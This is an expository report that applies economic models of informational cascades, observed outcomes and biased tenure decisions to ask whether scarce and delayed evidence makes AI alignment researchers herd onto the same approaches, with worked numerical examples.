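# How scarce and delayed evidence of success affects herding in AI alignment research

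## Research cascades and what researchers can observe

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Some definitions also require a system's goals and values to match those of its makers. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most current work aims only at behavior because scientists understand so little about what goals today's systems have, if any. A newcomer to the field has to choose among quite different approaches. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgments of its answers), robustness (keeping a model well behaved on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), interpretability (working out from a model's internals what it computes) and evaluation.

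Alignment researchers find it hard to choose an approach based on evidence of success, because they can test it on present-day models but seldom on the more powerful systems they intend it for. They can much more easily see what everyone else is working on. Economists have studied people in roughly this position for more than thirty years, and their theory lets us ask precisely whether scarce and late evidence of success makes alignment researchers follow one another for longer than they otherwise would.

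### The standard cascade model

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modeled rational people with no desire to conform who decide one after another whether to adopt a behavior. Each person has a little evidence of her own and can see what everyone before her chose. An informational cascade begins when her best decision is to copy the people before her, regardless of her own evidence.

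Banerjee (1992) independently reached much the same result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and one of his opening examples is the academic who chooses to work on a topic that is currently "hot". His simplest illustration has a hundred diners choosing between two restaurants, A and B, when the initial odds that A is better are 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine diners have private evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's evidence cancels the first's, so she falls back on the initial odds and also picks A. She would have chosen A whatever her own evidence was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. All hundred eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

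Suppose an approach to alignment is equally likely to work or fail, and researchers decide in turn whether to pursue it. Each has a private signal, which is evidence that others cannot see directly, such as an unpublished pilot experiment. The signal's precision is 0.6, meaning it has a 0.6 probability of correctly indicating whether the approach works. Each researcher sees all earlier choices, wants only to be right, and tosses a coin if the evidence balances exactly.

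The first researcher follows her signal, so her choice reveals it. If she takes up the approach and the second researcher also has a favorable signal, he takes it up too. If his signal is unfavorable, the two signals cancel and he tosses the coin. The third researcher sees both of them working on the approach, but her own signal is unfavorable. The chance that both would take it up is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48 if the approach works and 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28 if it does not. The public belief, which is the probability that the approach works given only what everyone can see, is therefore 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%. Her own signal lowers this to 0.192/(0.192 + 0.168), or 53%, which is still above one half, so she takes up the approach too.

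| Researcher | Earlier choices | Belief with a favorable signal | Belief with an unfavorable signal | Choice with an unfavorable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 60% | 40% | stays away |
| Second | one joined | 69% | 50% | tosses a coin |
| Third | two joined | 72% | 53% | joins |
| Tenth | nine joined | 72% | 53% | joins |

The last two rows are identical because the third researcher joins whichever signal she gets. The fourth therefore learns nothing from her joining and faces the same decision she did. By the time the tenth decides, seven more people have joined, and the public belief is still 63%.

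Two opening choices that differ cancel out, and the process starts afresh with the next pair. This seldom goes on for long. A cascade is under way after two choices with probability 76%, and after ten with probability above 99.9%. For signals of precision p, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch derived the probability that the eventual cascade is the correct one:

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

At p = 0.6, the chance of a correct cascade is 0.96/1.52, or about 63%. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be right 60% of the time, so watching colleagues improves her chances by only about three percentage points. If the researchers could pool a hundred such signals, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The chance of a correct cascade falls further when private evidence is weaker. *Information Cascades*, a dictionary entry by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, puts it at 51.33%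 for signals of precision 0.51, and shows that watching choices never captures more than half of the gain available from seeing everyone's signals.

A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little new evidence can end it. Suppose that, after a hundred researchers have joined, someone publishes a single unfavorable result of precision 0.6. The public belief falls from 63% to 53%. The next researcher with an unfavorable private signal now puts the approach's chances at 43% and stays away, and from then on researchers' choices carry information again.

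### Cascades, herds and shared evidence

A research cascade is a run of researchers who each choose a topic because earlier researchers chose it, whatever their own evidence. A herd is any run of identical choices, and its members may still be using their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the theory, describes models in which private signals can be arbitrarily strong. In these models, everyone ends up making the same choice, but each person would have chosen differently if her contrary evidence had been strong enough. The herd eventually settles on the right answer, though this may take very long. If there is a limit on how strong signals can be, a herd may settle on the wrong answer even when every member still uses her own evidence to some extent. An observer who sees only the identical choices cannot tell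 these cases apart.

Researchers may also agree because they have all read the same good paper. Hiding their colleagues' choices from them would distinguish this from a cascade. Those convinced by the paper would choose as before, whereas the researchers in the worked case would go back to their own signals and split about 60 to 40. Nobody can run that experiment on a whole field, so a rising count of papers on a topic is weak evidence of a cascade. *Critical Market Crashes*, a review of research on financial crashes, uses "empirical herding" for people behaving similarly, without specifying why. It also describes "investigative herding", where an analyst looks into something because he expects others to do the same. Researchers may choose many of their topics this way.

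*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) points out that cascades and an innate tendency to conform can produce very similar behavior for different reasons. The reasons matter because they imply different responses to new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues argued in 1992 that uniformity becomes more robust as more people join if it comes from sanctions, a taste for conformity or the material advantages of doing what others do, while a cascade stays fragile however long it lasts. Better evidence about which approaches work should therefore break up a mistaken research cascade fairly easily, but it may have much less effect when funding keeps researchers on the same approach.

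### Where the model fits research badly

Parts of the model apply well to research. Researchers choose topics in sequence and can see what others chose, and Banerjee himself named academic research as a setting where people might plausibly know the whole history of earlier choices. The choice is also often coarse, since a doctoral student usually picks one topic. People reveal less of what they know through coarse choices than through finely adjusted ones. When a researcher gives a method one day a week, her colleagues learn more about her view of it than they would from a simple yes or no.

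Other parts of the model do not carry over to research. In the model, each person chooses once, in a fixed order, and never revisits the decision, whereas researchers can wait or leave. The 2021 survey covers both possibilities. If people can wait and some have better evidence than others, the best-informed person gains least from waiting and moves first. Everyone else then follows at once, relying on that one person's signal. If people can also abandon projects and keep receiving private evidence, as firms do in a 1994 model by Caplin and Leahy, a long quiet period can end in a sudden mass exit, and the participants eventually get the answer right. Being able to switch therefore keeps mistakes from becoming permanent, at least when people continue to gather their own evidence about the topic. Whether alignment researchers do so after joining a popular line of work is an empirical question.

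Rewards are a bigger difference between the model and research. People in the model gain only from being right, but researchers also need jobs, grants and citations, which they may get long before anyone knows whether their approach works. These rewards could weaken or strengthen herding. Academia gives extra rewards for being first, and Banerjee considered this in an extension of his model. The reward for originality makes people with evidence of their own resist the herd for longer. People with no evidence still follow others, however, and eventually so many have made the same choice that the informed give up the reward and join them. Rewards that grow with the number of people on a topic strengthen herding in Banerjee's analysis, and if the effect is strong enough, everyone makes the same choice. Shared tools and dedicated funding programs plausibly create rewards of this kind.

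People who overrate their own evidence break or delay cascades, which leaves more information for those who come later. Such people are probably more common in research than elsewhere.

### Choices, reasons and outcomes

The most obvious objection to treating topic choice as a cascade is that scientists publish their reasons. In the standard model, researchers see only what their colleagues chose. If they could also see all the private signals, evidence would keep accumulating and later researchers would almost surely choose correctly.

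Publication moves research toward that ideal, but probably not all the way. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that even among physicists, few can carefully examine the evidence on every major theory, so most must rely on other people's decisions rather than their arguments. A pilot experiment that led someone to drop a topic may never be published. Even when people share some of their evidence, wrong cascades can still form and last forever, as in a version of the model in the 2021 survey where each person sees the private signal of the person immediately before her. People may also be dishonest about their reasons. Banerjee noted that if people benefit even slightly when others choose as they did, they all have an incentive to claim a supporting signal, including those who had none.

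An outcome, as distinct from a choice or a reason, is whether an approach achieves its purpose, which in alignment means helping make powerful systems safe. A benchmark score or a demonstration on a present-day model is a proxy, a measurable result that researchers use in place of the outcome. Observing outcomes could in principle correct everyone at once, although Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their dictionary entry that inefficient cascades can survive even when people observe their predecessors' payoffs. Whether outcomes correct mistakes depends largely on the evidence about them, which can be poor in four ways.

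How often public evidence arrives is one factor in whether a cascade is correct. In a 1992 calculation, Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that each person's private signal was right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, a line of a thousand people ended up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public report per thousand people raised this to 86%, and ten raised it to 98%, though each report was no better than one person's private signal. If this carries over to research even roughly, a little evidence about outcomes makes a large difference compared with none.

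Imprecise reports are a separate problem from rare ones. Many imprecise reports can be informative together if their errors are independent, as in that calculation, but ten tests of a method on the same small model may all share one flaw and provide little more evidence than one test. An imprecise report can even do harm if it comes early. In the worked case, if a public result of precision 0.61 appears before anyone has chosen, it slightly outweighs any single private signal, so everybody follows it. The field is then right 61% of the time, compared with 63% without the result. Ground truth is thin when people rarely observe outcomes, or observe them with so much error that one report tells them little.

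Feedback is slow when researchers learn an approach's outcome long after choosing it. The delay is easiest to measure by the number of choices others make in the meantime. If each person's signal is correct with probability 0.6, there is a 94% chance that a cascade has begun after four choices, so an outcome that takes longer than that to appear will usually come too late to prevent one. It can still end a mistaken cascade, but by then more people have spent years on the approach. Banerjee's model is the extreme case, because options are tested only after the last person has chosen.

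The remaining property is coverage, meaning whether any evidence arrives about approaches that nobody tries. In Banerjee's model, only the options that somebody chose are tested, so if nobody chose the one that works, it stays undiscovered. Frequent, precise and prompt results on a popular approach do not remedy this. When everyone abandons a good approach, the mistake is therefore harder to detect than when they crowd into a bad one, because work on the bad approach at least produces results that could expose it.

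## Mathematical models of cascades with and without observed outcomes

In the standard model, people see what others chose but not how those choices turned out, so a cascade lasts until outside news arrives. Cao and Hirshleifer (2002), in *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, extended the model so that each person also sees the payoffs of everyone before her. They found that payoffs can end a cascade without outside news, since a long run of people choosing a bad option should produce a long run of bad payoffs. However, a wrong cascade can still last forever if the popular option is adequate and no one tries a better one.

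### Options that nobody tests

Their simplest example has two projects. Everyone knows that Project Z pays exactly 1. Project Y pays either 0 or 2, and its expected payoff is initially slightly below 1. Each person has a private signal about Y, and a favorable signal raises Y's expected payoff above 1.

Suppose the first person's signal is unfavorable. She chooses Z, and her choice reveals her signal. Even if the second person's signal is favorable, it only cancels hers. Y's expected value returns to its initial level, just below 1, so he chooses Z too. Everyone after him is in the same position. They see Z yield 1, which they already knew it would, and learn nothing about Y.

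If Y is the better project and signals have a precision of 0.6, the first person's signal is wrong 40% of the time, and in those cases nobody ever tries Y. Adding more people would not reduce that 40%, and neither would better measurement, since people already observe payoffs perfectly. If the first person instead tries Y when Z is better, everyone immediately learns from Y's payoff that Z is better. An alignment approach that gives modest but dependable results on current models could plausibly correspond to Z.

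Payoffs in research usually involve luck, and Cao and Hirshleifer's general model allows for this. Each project is in a good or bad state, and people who choose the same project can get different payoffs. A long enough run of bad payoffs drives people away from a popular project without any outside news. However, each payoff is still evidence only about the project that produced it.

Cao and Hirshleifer's numerical example shows how people can keep choosing the worse of two projects if it succeeds often enough. Project Y succeeds 80% of the time if it is good and 20% if it is bad. For Z, the rates are 70% and 30%. Private signals have a precision of 0.8 for Y and 0.6 for Z. Suppose both projects are good, so that Y is better by ten percentage points, but the first person gets a misleading signal about Y, chooses Z and succeeds. The second person now chooses Z even if his own signals favor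 Y and count against Z. His favorable signal about Y only cancels the first person's unfavorable one, and Z's success is stronger evidence than his unfavorable signal about Z. He is therefore in a wrong cascade, although everyone can see the outcomes. The cascade breaks only if Z's failures catch up with its successes. Cao and Hirshleifer showed that there is a positive chance of this never happening, and with their figures that chance is 1 − 0.3/0.7, or 57%.

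People can still settle on the worse option when they observe outcomes exactly. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an example from Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011) in which option A yields 1 or −1, option B yields 2 or −2, and a single trial reveals an option's payoff. If early evidence favors A and it yields 1, people may keep choosing it and never learn that B yields 2. Trying B is then worthwhile only for someone who thinks it has more than a 75% chance of yielding 2. If people start from even odds and each signal is correct 60% of the time, reaching that threshold takes three more favorable signals than unfavorable ones. Each person has only one signal about B, and people who choose A regardless of their own signals don't reveal them to others.

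People who follow others therefore leave less evidence for those who come later. They don't reveal their private evidence, and they produce none about the options they pass over. But an option can also go untested without a cascade. Cao and Hirshleifer cite a 1974 model by Rothschild in which a single decision-maker, with nobody to imitate, can sensibly stop experimenting while still quite unsure which option is better.

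They also proved that noise in the outcomes and noise in the reports of them have the same effect. Reports may be equally hard to learn from whether a safety method works only on some systems or works consistently but researchers measure it badly. In both cases, reports can eventually break a cascade if their distribution differs between a good project and a bad one, but a wrong cascade can also last forever.

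### How many reports it takes to end a cascade

The length of a wrong cascade depends on how informative each public report is. The calculation below is original and continues the earlier example, in which private signals have a precision of 0.6. The approach does not work, but two researchers have joined it. The public belief that it works is 63%, so everyone now joins regardless of their own signal. Public reports on the approach then start to arrive. Each is correct with a known probability r, and their errors are independent, which would not hold for tests that share a flaw.

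It is easiest to work in odds. A public belief of 63% corresponds to odds of 12 to 7 that the approach works. An unfavorable private signal multiplies these by 2/3, leaving 8 to 7, so even a researcher with such a signal joins. An unfavorable report multiplies the odds by (1 − r)/r and a favorable one multiplies them by r/(1 − r), so only the difference between the two counts matters. The cascade ends once unfavorable reports lead by k, the smallest whole number for which

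(12/7) × (2/3) × [(1 − r)/r]^k < 1

Because the approach does not work, each report is unfavorable with probability r, and the lead of unfavorable reports over favorable ones grows by an average of 2r − 1 per report. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes k/(2r − 1) reports on average.

| Precision of each report | Lead needed | Average number of reports | Average wait if each report appears 20 researchers late | Chance of ever ending a cascade on an approach that works |
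|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.25 | 21.25 researchers | 11% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 25 researchers | 67% |
| 0.52 | 2 | 50 | 70 researchers | 85% |
| 0.51 | 4 | 200 | 220 researchers | 85% |

The fourth column is based on one report for every researcher who joins. The delay adds 20 researchers to the wait in every row, while low precision multiplies the number of reports needed. Lowering precision from 0.52 to 0.51 halves the margin over a coin toss and quadruples the number of reports. Delay accounts for nearly all of the wait when precision is 0.90 and about a tenth of it when precision is 0.51. If only one researcher in ten produced a report, the part of the wait that depends on precision would be ten times as long.

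Delay adds a fixed wait only when tests overlap. If researchers wait for each result before starting the next test, the delay repeats with every test. At a precision of 0.6 that would mean five delays on average, so the effects of slow and imprecise feedback would compound.

The number of reports needed to end a cascade varies widely around these averages. At a precision of 0.6, the first report has a 60% chance of ending the cascade, but the average is five reports because a few lucky early results can sustain a bad approach for a long time.

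Ending a cascade is also easier than correcting the mistake. One unfavorable report of precision 0.6 makes researchers act on their private signals again, but if no more reports arrive, there is a 53% chance that they fall back into the same wrong cascade, because it takes only a little more encouragement to restart it. A single unfavorable report of precision 0.9 lowers the public belief to 16%, and even a researcher with a favorable private signal then puts the approach's chances at only 22%. Everybody therefore avoids the approach, and this new cascade replaces the old one without researchers ever acting on their private signals again. A single unfavorable report has this effect at any precision above 0.72.

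A cascade can collapse even when the approach works, so a collapse is not always a correction. The last column of the table shows that reports of precision 0.6 have a two-in-three chance of ending such a cascade at some point.

### When earlier or better reports do harm

Cao and Hirshleifer constructed a second pair of projects to show that visible payoffs can make people's choices worse on average. Y pays either nothing or slightly more than 2, and Z pays either slightly less or slightly more than 1, with equal odds in both cases. People have private signals about Y only, and only Z's payoff can become visible.

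If no payoffs are visible, one unfavorable signal about Y leads the first person to choose Z. A second person with a favorable signal still tries Y, because the two signals cancel and Y is worth slightly more on the initial odds. It therefore takes two unfavorable signals to start a cascade on Z. Suppose instead that everyone sees Z's payoff as soon as the first person chooses it, and it is the higher of the two possible amounts. Z now looks slightly better than Y does on the initial odds, so the second person chooses Z despite a favorable signal about Y. Everyone after that does the same, so one unfavorable signal is enough to start the cascade.

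If Z's payoff becomes visible one turn later, the second person has to choose without seeing it, so he acts on his own signal, and those after him can infer what it was. In this example, delay helps because people reveal more of their private evidence before the outcome influences them.

With signals of precision 0.6, Cao and Hirshleifer's formulas imply that people late in the sequence choose the better project 63.2% of the time if payoffs stay hidden and 61.6% if they see Z's payoff immediately. Delaying the report of Z's payoff by one turn brings the figure back to 63.2%. It also makes average payoffs higher than if payoffs had stayed hidden, but only by about 2% of the small difference between Z's payoff and 1. Almost all of the advantage of delay therefore comes from avoiding the early report, and hiding the payoff forever would do nearly as well.

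The result is valid but narrow. It applies to a delay of one person's turn, in a setting where people see the outcome of only one of the two projects. It gives no reason to think that a delay lasting hundreds of choices is better than a short one. It does suggest that early results favoring an easily tested approach can be dangerous if nobody can yet test its main rival.

Bikhchandani and colleagues report a 2016 result by Le, Subramanian and Berry that when people who adopt an option leave reviews, more precise reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely. Better public information makes people stop using their own signals sooner, so later people can learn less from earlier choices. The survey calls this countervailing adjustment.

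The example with private signals of precision 0.6 illustrates this, again as an original calculation. Suppose every researcher who joins an approach produces one public report before the next researcher chooses, while those who stay away produce none. The approach works, and the first researcher joins it, but her report is misleadingly unfavorable. If reports have a precision of 0.69, a second researcher with a favorable signal puts the chance that the approach works at 50.3%. He joins and produces another report, which may correct the first. If reports have a precision of 0.70, he puts the chance at 49.1% and stays away, as does everyone after him, so no further reports appear.

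| Precision of reports | A working approach ends up abandoned | A failing approach keeps its followers | Average chance of a lasting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.69 | 53% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 37% | 0% | 18% |
| 1.00 | 28% | 0% | 14% |

Reports of any precision in the table are better than none on average, but increasing precision from 0.69 to 0.70 raises the chance of a lasting mistake from 26% to 29%. The difference between the second and third columns is more important. A failing approach always loses its followers eventually, because they keep producing evidence against it, but a working approach is about as likely to be abandoned with reports of precision 0.9 as with no reports. Most of these mistakes happen when the first researchers have unfavorable private signals and never join, or when an unlucky first report deters everyone.

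If an alignment approach produces evidence only while people work on it, better feedback should do much more to move researchers away from overcrowded approaches that fail than to draw them to neglected ones that would succeed. Economists have found the same asymmetry in product ratings. *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings* (Conlon, Healy and Yoon) describes a 2015 model by Yoon in which ratings make cascades form earlier and can leave buyers worse off. Once people stop buying a product, it gets no new ratings that could revive demand.

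### Private outcomes and partly hidden choices

Researchers can often see that a colleague is still working on a topic without knowing how the work is going. Narayanan (2022), in *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*, models this situation with a group whose members repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one. Members see each other's choices but only their own payoffs. A bad risky option always loses money and a good one sometimes succeeds, so one success proves that the option is good.

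Narayanan examined equilibria in which each person tries the risky option until a set date. Someone who has had only failures by then gives up, and someone who has had a success continues forever. When a person continues past her date, the others infer that she has succeeded and all take up the risky option permanently. They could infer only her expectations from her decision to start.

News of success can spread well when researchers see whether their colleagues persist. Suppose the risky option is good and succeeds in one attempt out of ten. Someone who tries it three times on her own has a 73% chance of seeing only failures. If ten people each try it three times, the chance that all of them see only failures and give up is about 4%. This result depends on a single success being conclusive, but a successful demonstration on a present-day model is not. A colleague's persistence is also weaker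 evidence if she might be staying for the funding.

People in this model also have a reason to let others experiment, because they can wait and see whether the others carry on. When they start with the same beliefs, each explores less than she would alone. When their beliefs differ, a less optimistic person may explore more than she would alone. If she stopped early, her more optimistic colleagues might become discouraged and stop too, and she would learn less from them.

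Making payoffs public does not remove this temptation. Narayanan notes that in a 1999 model by Bolton and Harris, where everyone sees both choices and payoffs, people explore less than they would alone. In work by Heidhues and colleagues (2015), people with common beliefs who see each other's payoffs cannot reach the efficient amount of exploration in a Nash equilibrium, even if they can talk. If payoffs are private and people can talk, they can reach it under some conditions. Visible outcomes therefore help people learn from experiments but can lead them to run fewer.

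In other models, people see outcomes but not the choices behind them. Alignment researchers would face this problem if companies announced that their AI models had become safer without revealing their methods. *Learning from Others' Outcomes* (Wolitzky, 2018) models people who choose between a safe and a risky option after seeing how earlier choices turned out. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, if the risky option may be more likely to succeed than the safe one, decisions become nearly efficient when people see many outcomes. If the risky option is cheaper but always less likely to succeed, people may never learn its true value, however many outcomes they see. A success might mean that the risky option works, or only that someone chose the safe one.

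Accurate private signals can make this confusion worse. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, found that learning succeeds when private signals are very noisy but fails when they are very accurate. Accurate signals make other people's hidden choices harder to predict, which makes their outcomes harder to interpret. This should matter less in research, because a published result normally comes with a description of the method.

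Copying can make a herd more informative. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models people who see only how many of the last few choices went to a risky option. Some know whether the option is good. Of the rest, those with low costs take it anyway, and those with high costs take it only if they see an unbroken run of others doing so. When people see at least two past choices, more copying by those with high costs makes such a run better evidence that the option is good. Copying lengthens runs, so the run someone sees is more likely to be part of a longer one, which contains more choices by people who know the truth.

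The effect can be large. Suppose a fifth of people know whether an option is good, half have high costs, and everyone sees the last five choices. Antić and Pei's formula implies that seeing five people in a row choose the option raises the belief that it is good from 50% to 71% if uninformed high-cost people never copy, and to 88% if they always do. Widespread copying alone therefore does not show that a research topic's popularity is uninformative. However, this result depends on some people knowing for certain whether the option is good, and probably nobody in alignment does. The effect can also reverse if people discover an option only by seeing others take it, as newcomers to a research topic often do. The model does not include observed outcomes, so it cannot show how delays in observing them affect herding.

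### Fragile cascades that last a long time

A standard cascade stays fragile however many people join it, but it can still last a long time if news rarely arrives. Its fragility is therefore compatible with the idea that cascades in alignment are long-lived. If a report of precision 0.6 appears once every hundred choices, a wrong cascade in the earlier example survives for 500 choices on average, even though a single report could end it. On this account, people stay because they have heard nothing new, so we can't infer strong conviction from how long they have stayed.

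Alignment researchers regularly see new papers, criticisms, failed replications and new generations of models. Any one of these could break a cascade if it is as informative about the outcome as one researcher's private evidence. If a topic has stayed popular through years of such news, a standard cascade is a poor explanation unless the news reveals very little about whether the approach will work on powerful systems.

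Public reports could really have a precision as low as 0.51. At that precision, ending the cascade took 200 reports on average, assuming private signals had a precision of 0.6. But if nobody can test an approach on the systems it is meant for, private evidence is likely to be weak as well. If private signals also have a precision of 0.51, the cascade starts on weaker evidence, so it ends once there is one more unfavorable report than favorable ones. This takes 50 reports on average. Weak public evidence of success therefore prolongs a cascade most when it is much less informative than the private evidence that started the cascade.

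News can also have no effect because people do not look at it. Cao and Hirshleifer studied a version of their model in which each person can pay a small fee to learn everything her predecessor knows, including what the predecessor learned from others. If this is free, information can pass down the line without loss and people eventually choose correctly. If there is any fee, however small, someone eventually decides it is not worth paying, and from then on everybody follows without asking. Nobody considers that her inquiry would have helped those after her. Reading a technical paper carefully is a far greater burden than a token fee, so a published criticism may leave a cascade intact because too few of the people choosing topics have studied it.

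Mistakes in reasoning can remove the fragility of cascades. The standard model assumes people realize that most of their predecessors were copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Bohren in which people may misjudge how many of their predecessors could see earlier choices. If they badly underestimate the number, they treat a long run of identical choices as a large body of independent evidence and grow ever more certain of an answer that may be wrong.

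In the worked example, someone who makes this error completely would read ten joiners as ten favorable signals of precision 0.6 and put the approach's chances at 98% instead of 63%. Each additional joiner would also cancel one unfavorable report of the same precision, so with one report per joiner, confidence would never fall, even if every report were unfavorable. A long-lived cascade in a field with plenty of news is much easier to explain if researchers make this error. In Bohren's model, people who make the opposite error, overestimating how much others copy, never settle.

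A few people who ignore everyone else and act on their own signals can largely replace public reports. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018) added such people to a cascade model in *How fragile are information cascades?* Others know how common these people are but cannot tell who they are. Each departure from a wrong cascade therefore carries some information, and enough departures end it. Peres and colleagues proved that it is best for the share of such people to shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is a person's place in the line. The chance of error then falls at the same rate.

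If each person's signal is right 60% of the time, their formula implies that roughly the first hundred people should all rely on their own evidence, but only about one in ten should do so by the thousandth person. The thousandth person would then be wrong about 4% of the time, compared with 37% for late arrivals in the standard cascade. A field can therefore correct itself without observing outcomes, but only if some researchers keep gathering their own evidence and acting on it. When signals are weak, many researchers need to do this at the start.

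Even the possibility of change can break a standard cascade. In an example that Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss, after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 10% chance that the better option is redrawn at random. The redraw often gives the same answer, so the better option changes with a probability of only 5%. Yet this possibility leads the next person to follow her own signal, and the prevailing choice eventually reverses with a probability of a little over 9%. If researchers thought that each new generation of AI models might change which approaches work, the standard theory would predict that they reconsider their topics whenever one appears, and sometimes abandon a sound approach as a result.

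## Models of scientific communities with weak tests

A wrong idea can last for years even if researchers don't copy each other as cascade models describe. Senior researchers decide whom to hire and which papers to publish. If they have only weak tests to judge by, their decisions can sustain a poor approach even when every researcher works on what she believes in.

### Hiring by people who favor their own approach

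The economist Milton Friedman argued that a lack of experiments makes the social sciences slower to discard false theories but does not stop them from doing so. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, built a model in which Friedman is right only if scientists are unbiased. Each scientist follows one of two paradigms. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Senior scientists train students, who adopt their supervisor's paradigm and keep it for life. Each student later applies for tenure (a permanent post), and a randomly chosen senior scientist decides whether to grant it. Those who get tenure train students of their own, and the rest leave.

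Unbiased evaluators would judge only the quality of a candidate's research, which depends partly on the paradigm and partly on skill and luck. They would reject a follower of the better paradigm with probability α. They would reject a follower of the worse one with a higher probability, which Akerlof and Michaillat call the field's power, and accept one with probability β, which is one minus the power.

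Akerlof and Michaillat then add a small bias, ε. Evaluators from the better paradigm reduce both α and β by a fraction ε, which helps their own side and hurts the other. Evaluators from the worse paradigm raise both by the same fraction. If power is at least α + ε/(1 + ε), the better paradigm always wins in the end. If power is lower, the better paradigm dies out whenever its initial share of senior scientists is below

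σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

Suppose unbiased evaluators would reject 30% of candidates from the better paradigm and 35% from the worse one, and the bias is 10%. The power of 0.35 is below the threshold of about 0.39, and the critical share is about 24%. If half of the senior scientists follow the better paradigm, 70% of its candidates get tenure, compared with 65% for the worse one. If only a tenth follow it, most of its candidates face a hostile evaluator, and their success rate falls to 67.6% while the worse paradigm's rises to 70.2%. The better paradigm's share then shrinks, which makes its candidates even more likely to face a hostile evaluator.

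The same formula gives the critical share for other values, with α still at 0.30:

| Power | Bias of 5% | Bias of 10% | Bias of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 40% | 45% | 47% |
| 0.35 | none | 24% | 37% |
| 0.40 | none | none | 22% |

"None" means the better paradigm wins from any starting share above zero. When tests barely distinguish the paradigms, even a small bias means the better one must start with almost half of the senior scientists to win.

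Low power only slows the spread of the better paradigm when there is no bias, as Friedman expected, but with bias it can make the better paradigm lose ground. Even without bias, the better paradigm might spread too slowly to help a field with a deadline. If each senior scientist trains one candidate a year and there is no bias, it takes about 9 years to grow from 10% to 90% of the field at a power of 0.80, and about 88 years at a power of 0.35.

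Slow feedback lowers power because power depends on what evaluators know when they decide. If a test's result is ten years away, it adds nothing to the power of this year's hiring decisions, even if the test will eventually identify the better approach with near certainty.

Power can also be low because evaluators ignore good tests. In the 1830s, the French physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled early in the illness had a 76% higher death rate than those bled later, but doctors kept bleeding patients for decades. Akerlof and Michaillat attribute this to the fact that physicians' professional advancement depended on their skill in existing treatments, and they explain the persistence of radical mastectomy similarly. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it independently.

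A paradigm that wins in this way is harder to dislodge than a cascade, which one unfavorable report can end. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, senior scientists never change their minds, and a single report has no effect unless it changes how they judge candidates. A lasting increase in power does help the better paradigm. In the worked case, if that paradigm has fallen to 10% of senior scientists, its share begins to grow only when power rises from 0.35 to above 0.374.

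### Publishing favorable results

Weak tests do further damage when researchers publish mainly their successes. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests one claim repeatedly until readers are confident enough to accept it as fact or reject it. Readers update correctly on each published result, but they don't account for the unpublished unfavorable ones.

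True claims almost always gain acceptance in this model, but false ones often do too. Nissen and colleagues considered a case where tests wrongly support a false claim 5% of the time and miss a true one 40% of the time, and readers require 99.9% certainty. They found that a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. The real ratio can be lower. In an analysis of antidepressant trials that Nissen and colleagues cite, 37 of 38 positive studies appeared as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies appeared as negative.

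The rate of false acceptance depends on how reliable the tests are. The figures below are this report's own calculation, based on the model of Nissen and colleagues but simplified so that tests are equally reliable for true and false claims. Readers start out 50% confident that a claim is true, accept it when their confidence reaches 95%, and reject it when their confidence falls to 5%. All favorable results are published.

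| Precision of each test | All unfavorable results published | Half published | One in five published | One in ten published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% | 5% | 24% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 23% | 82% | 97% |
| 0.60 | 4% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |

When tests have a precision of 0.6, the average published result moves readers toward a false claim unless researchers publish at least two-thirds of their unfavorable results. At a precision of 0.9, one-ninth is enough. If researchers publish less than the required share, demanding more evidence makes readers more likely to accept a false claim. For example, if researchers publish half of their unfavorable results and tests have a precision of 0.6, raising the standard for acceptance from 95% to 99.9% (and lowering the rejection threshold to match) increases false acceptance from 91% to 99.4%.

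In the earlier cascade example with public reports, a failing approach always lost its followers eventually. But if followers don't publish most of their unfavorable results and readers don't account for this, the followers' work can increase support for the approach.

Nissen and colleagues found that starting beliefs usually make little difference in this model, and matter strongly only when tests are prone to error and standards of evidence are weak. Suppose a claim is false, researchers publish every result, tests are right 60% of the time, and readers accept the claim once their confidence reaches 80% or reject it once their confidence falls to 20%. Readers who start out 69% confident end up accepting the claim 42% of the time, while those who start at 31% accept it 5% of the time. If tests are right 95% of the time, the first result settles the question, and readers accept the claim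 5% of the time from either starting point.

Readers could also fix the problem by requiring 99.9% certainty, which brings false acceptance below 0.2% from either starting point. But those who started at 69% would then need about 100 published tests on average, instead of 13. A field that cannot run that many independent tests has to accept a weaker standard or leave the question open. Under a weaker standard, the opinions of the first few people to work on a topic can decide the outcome.

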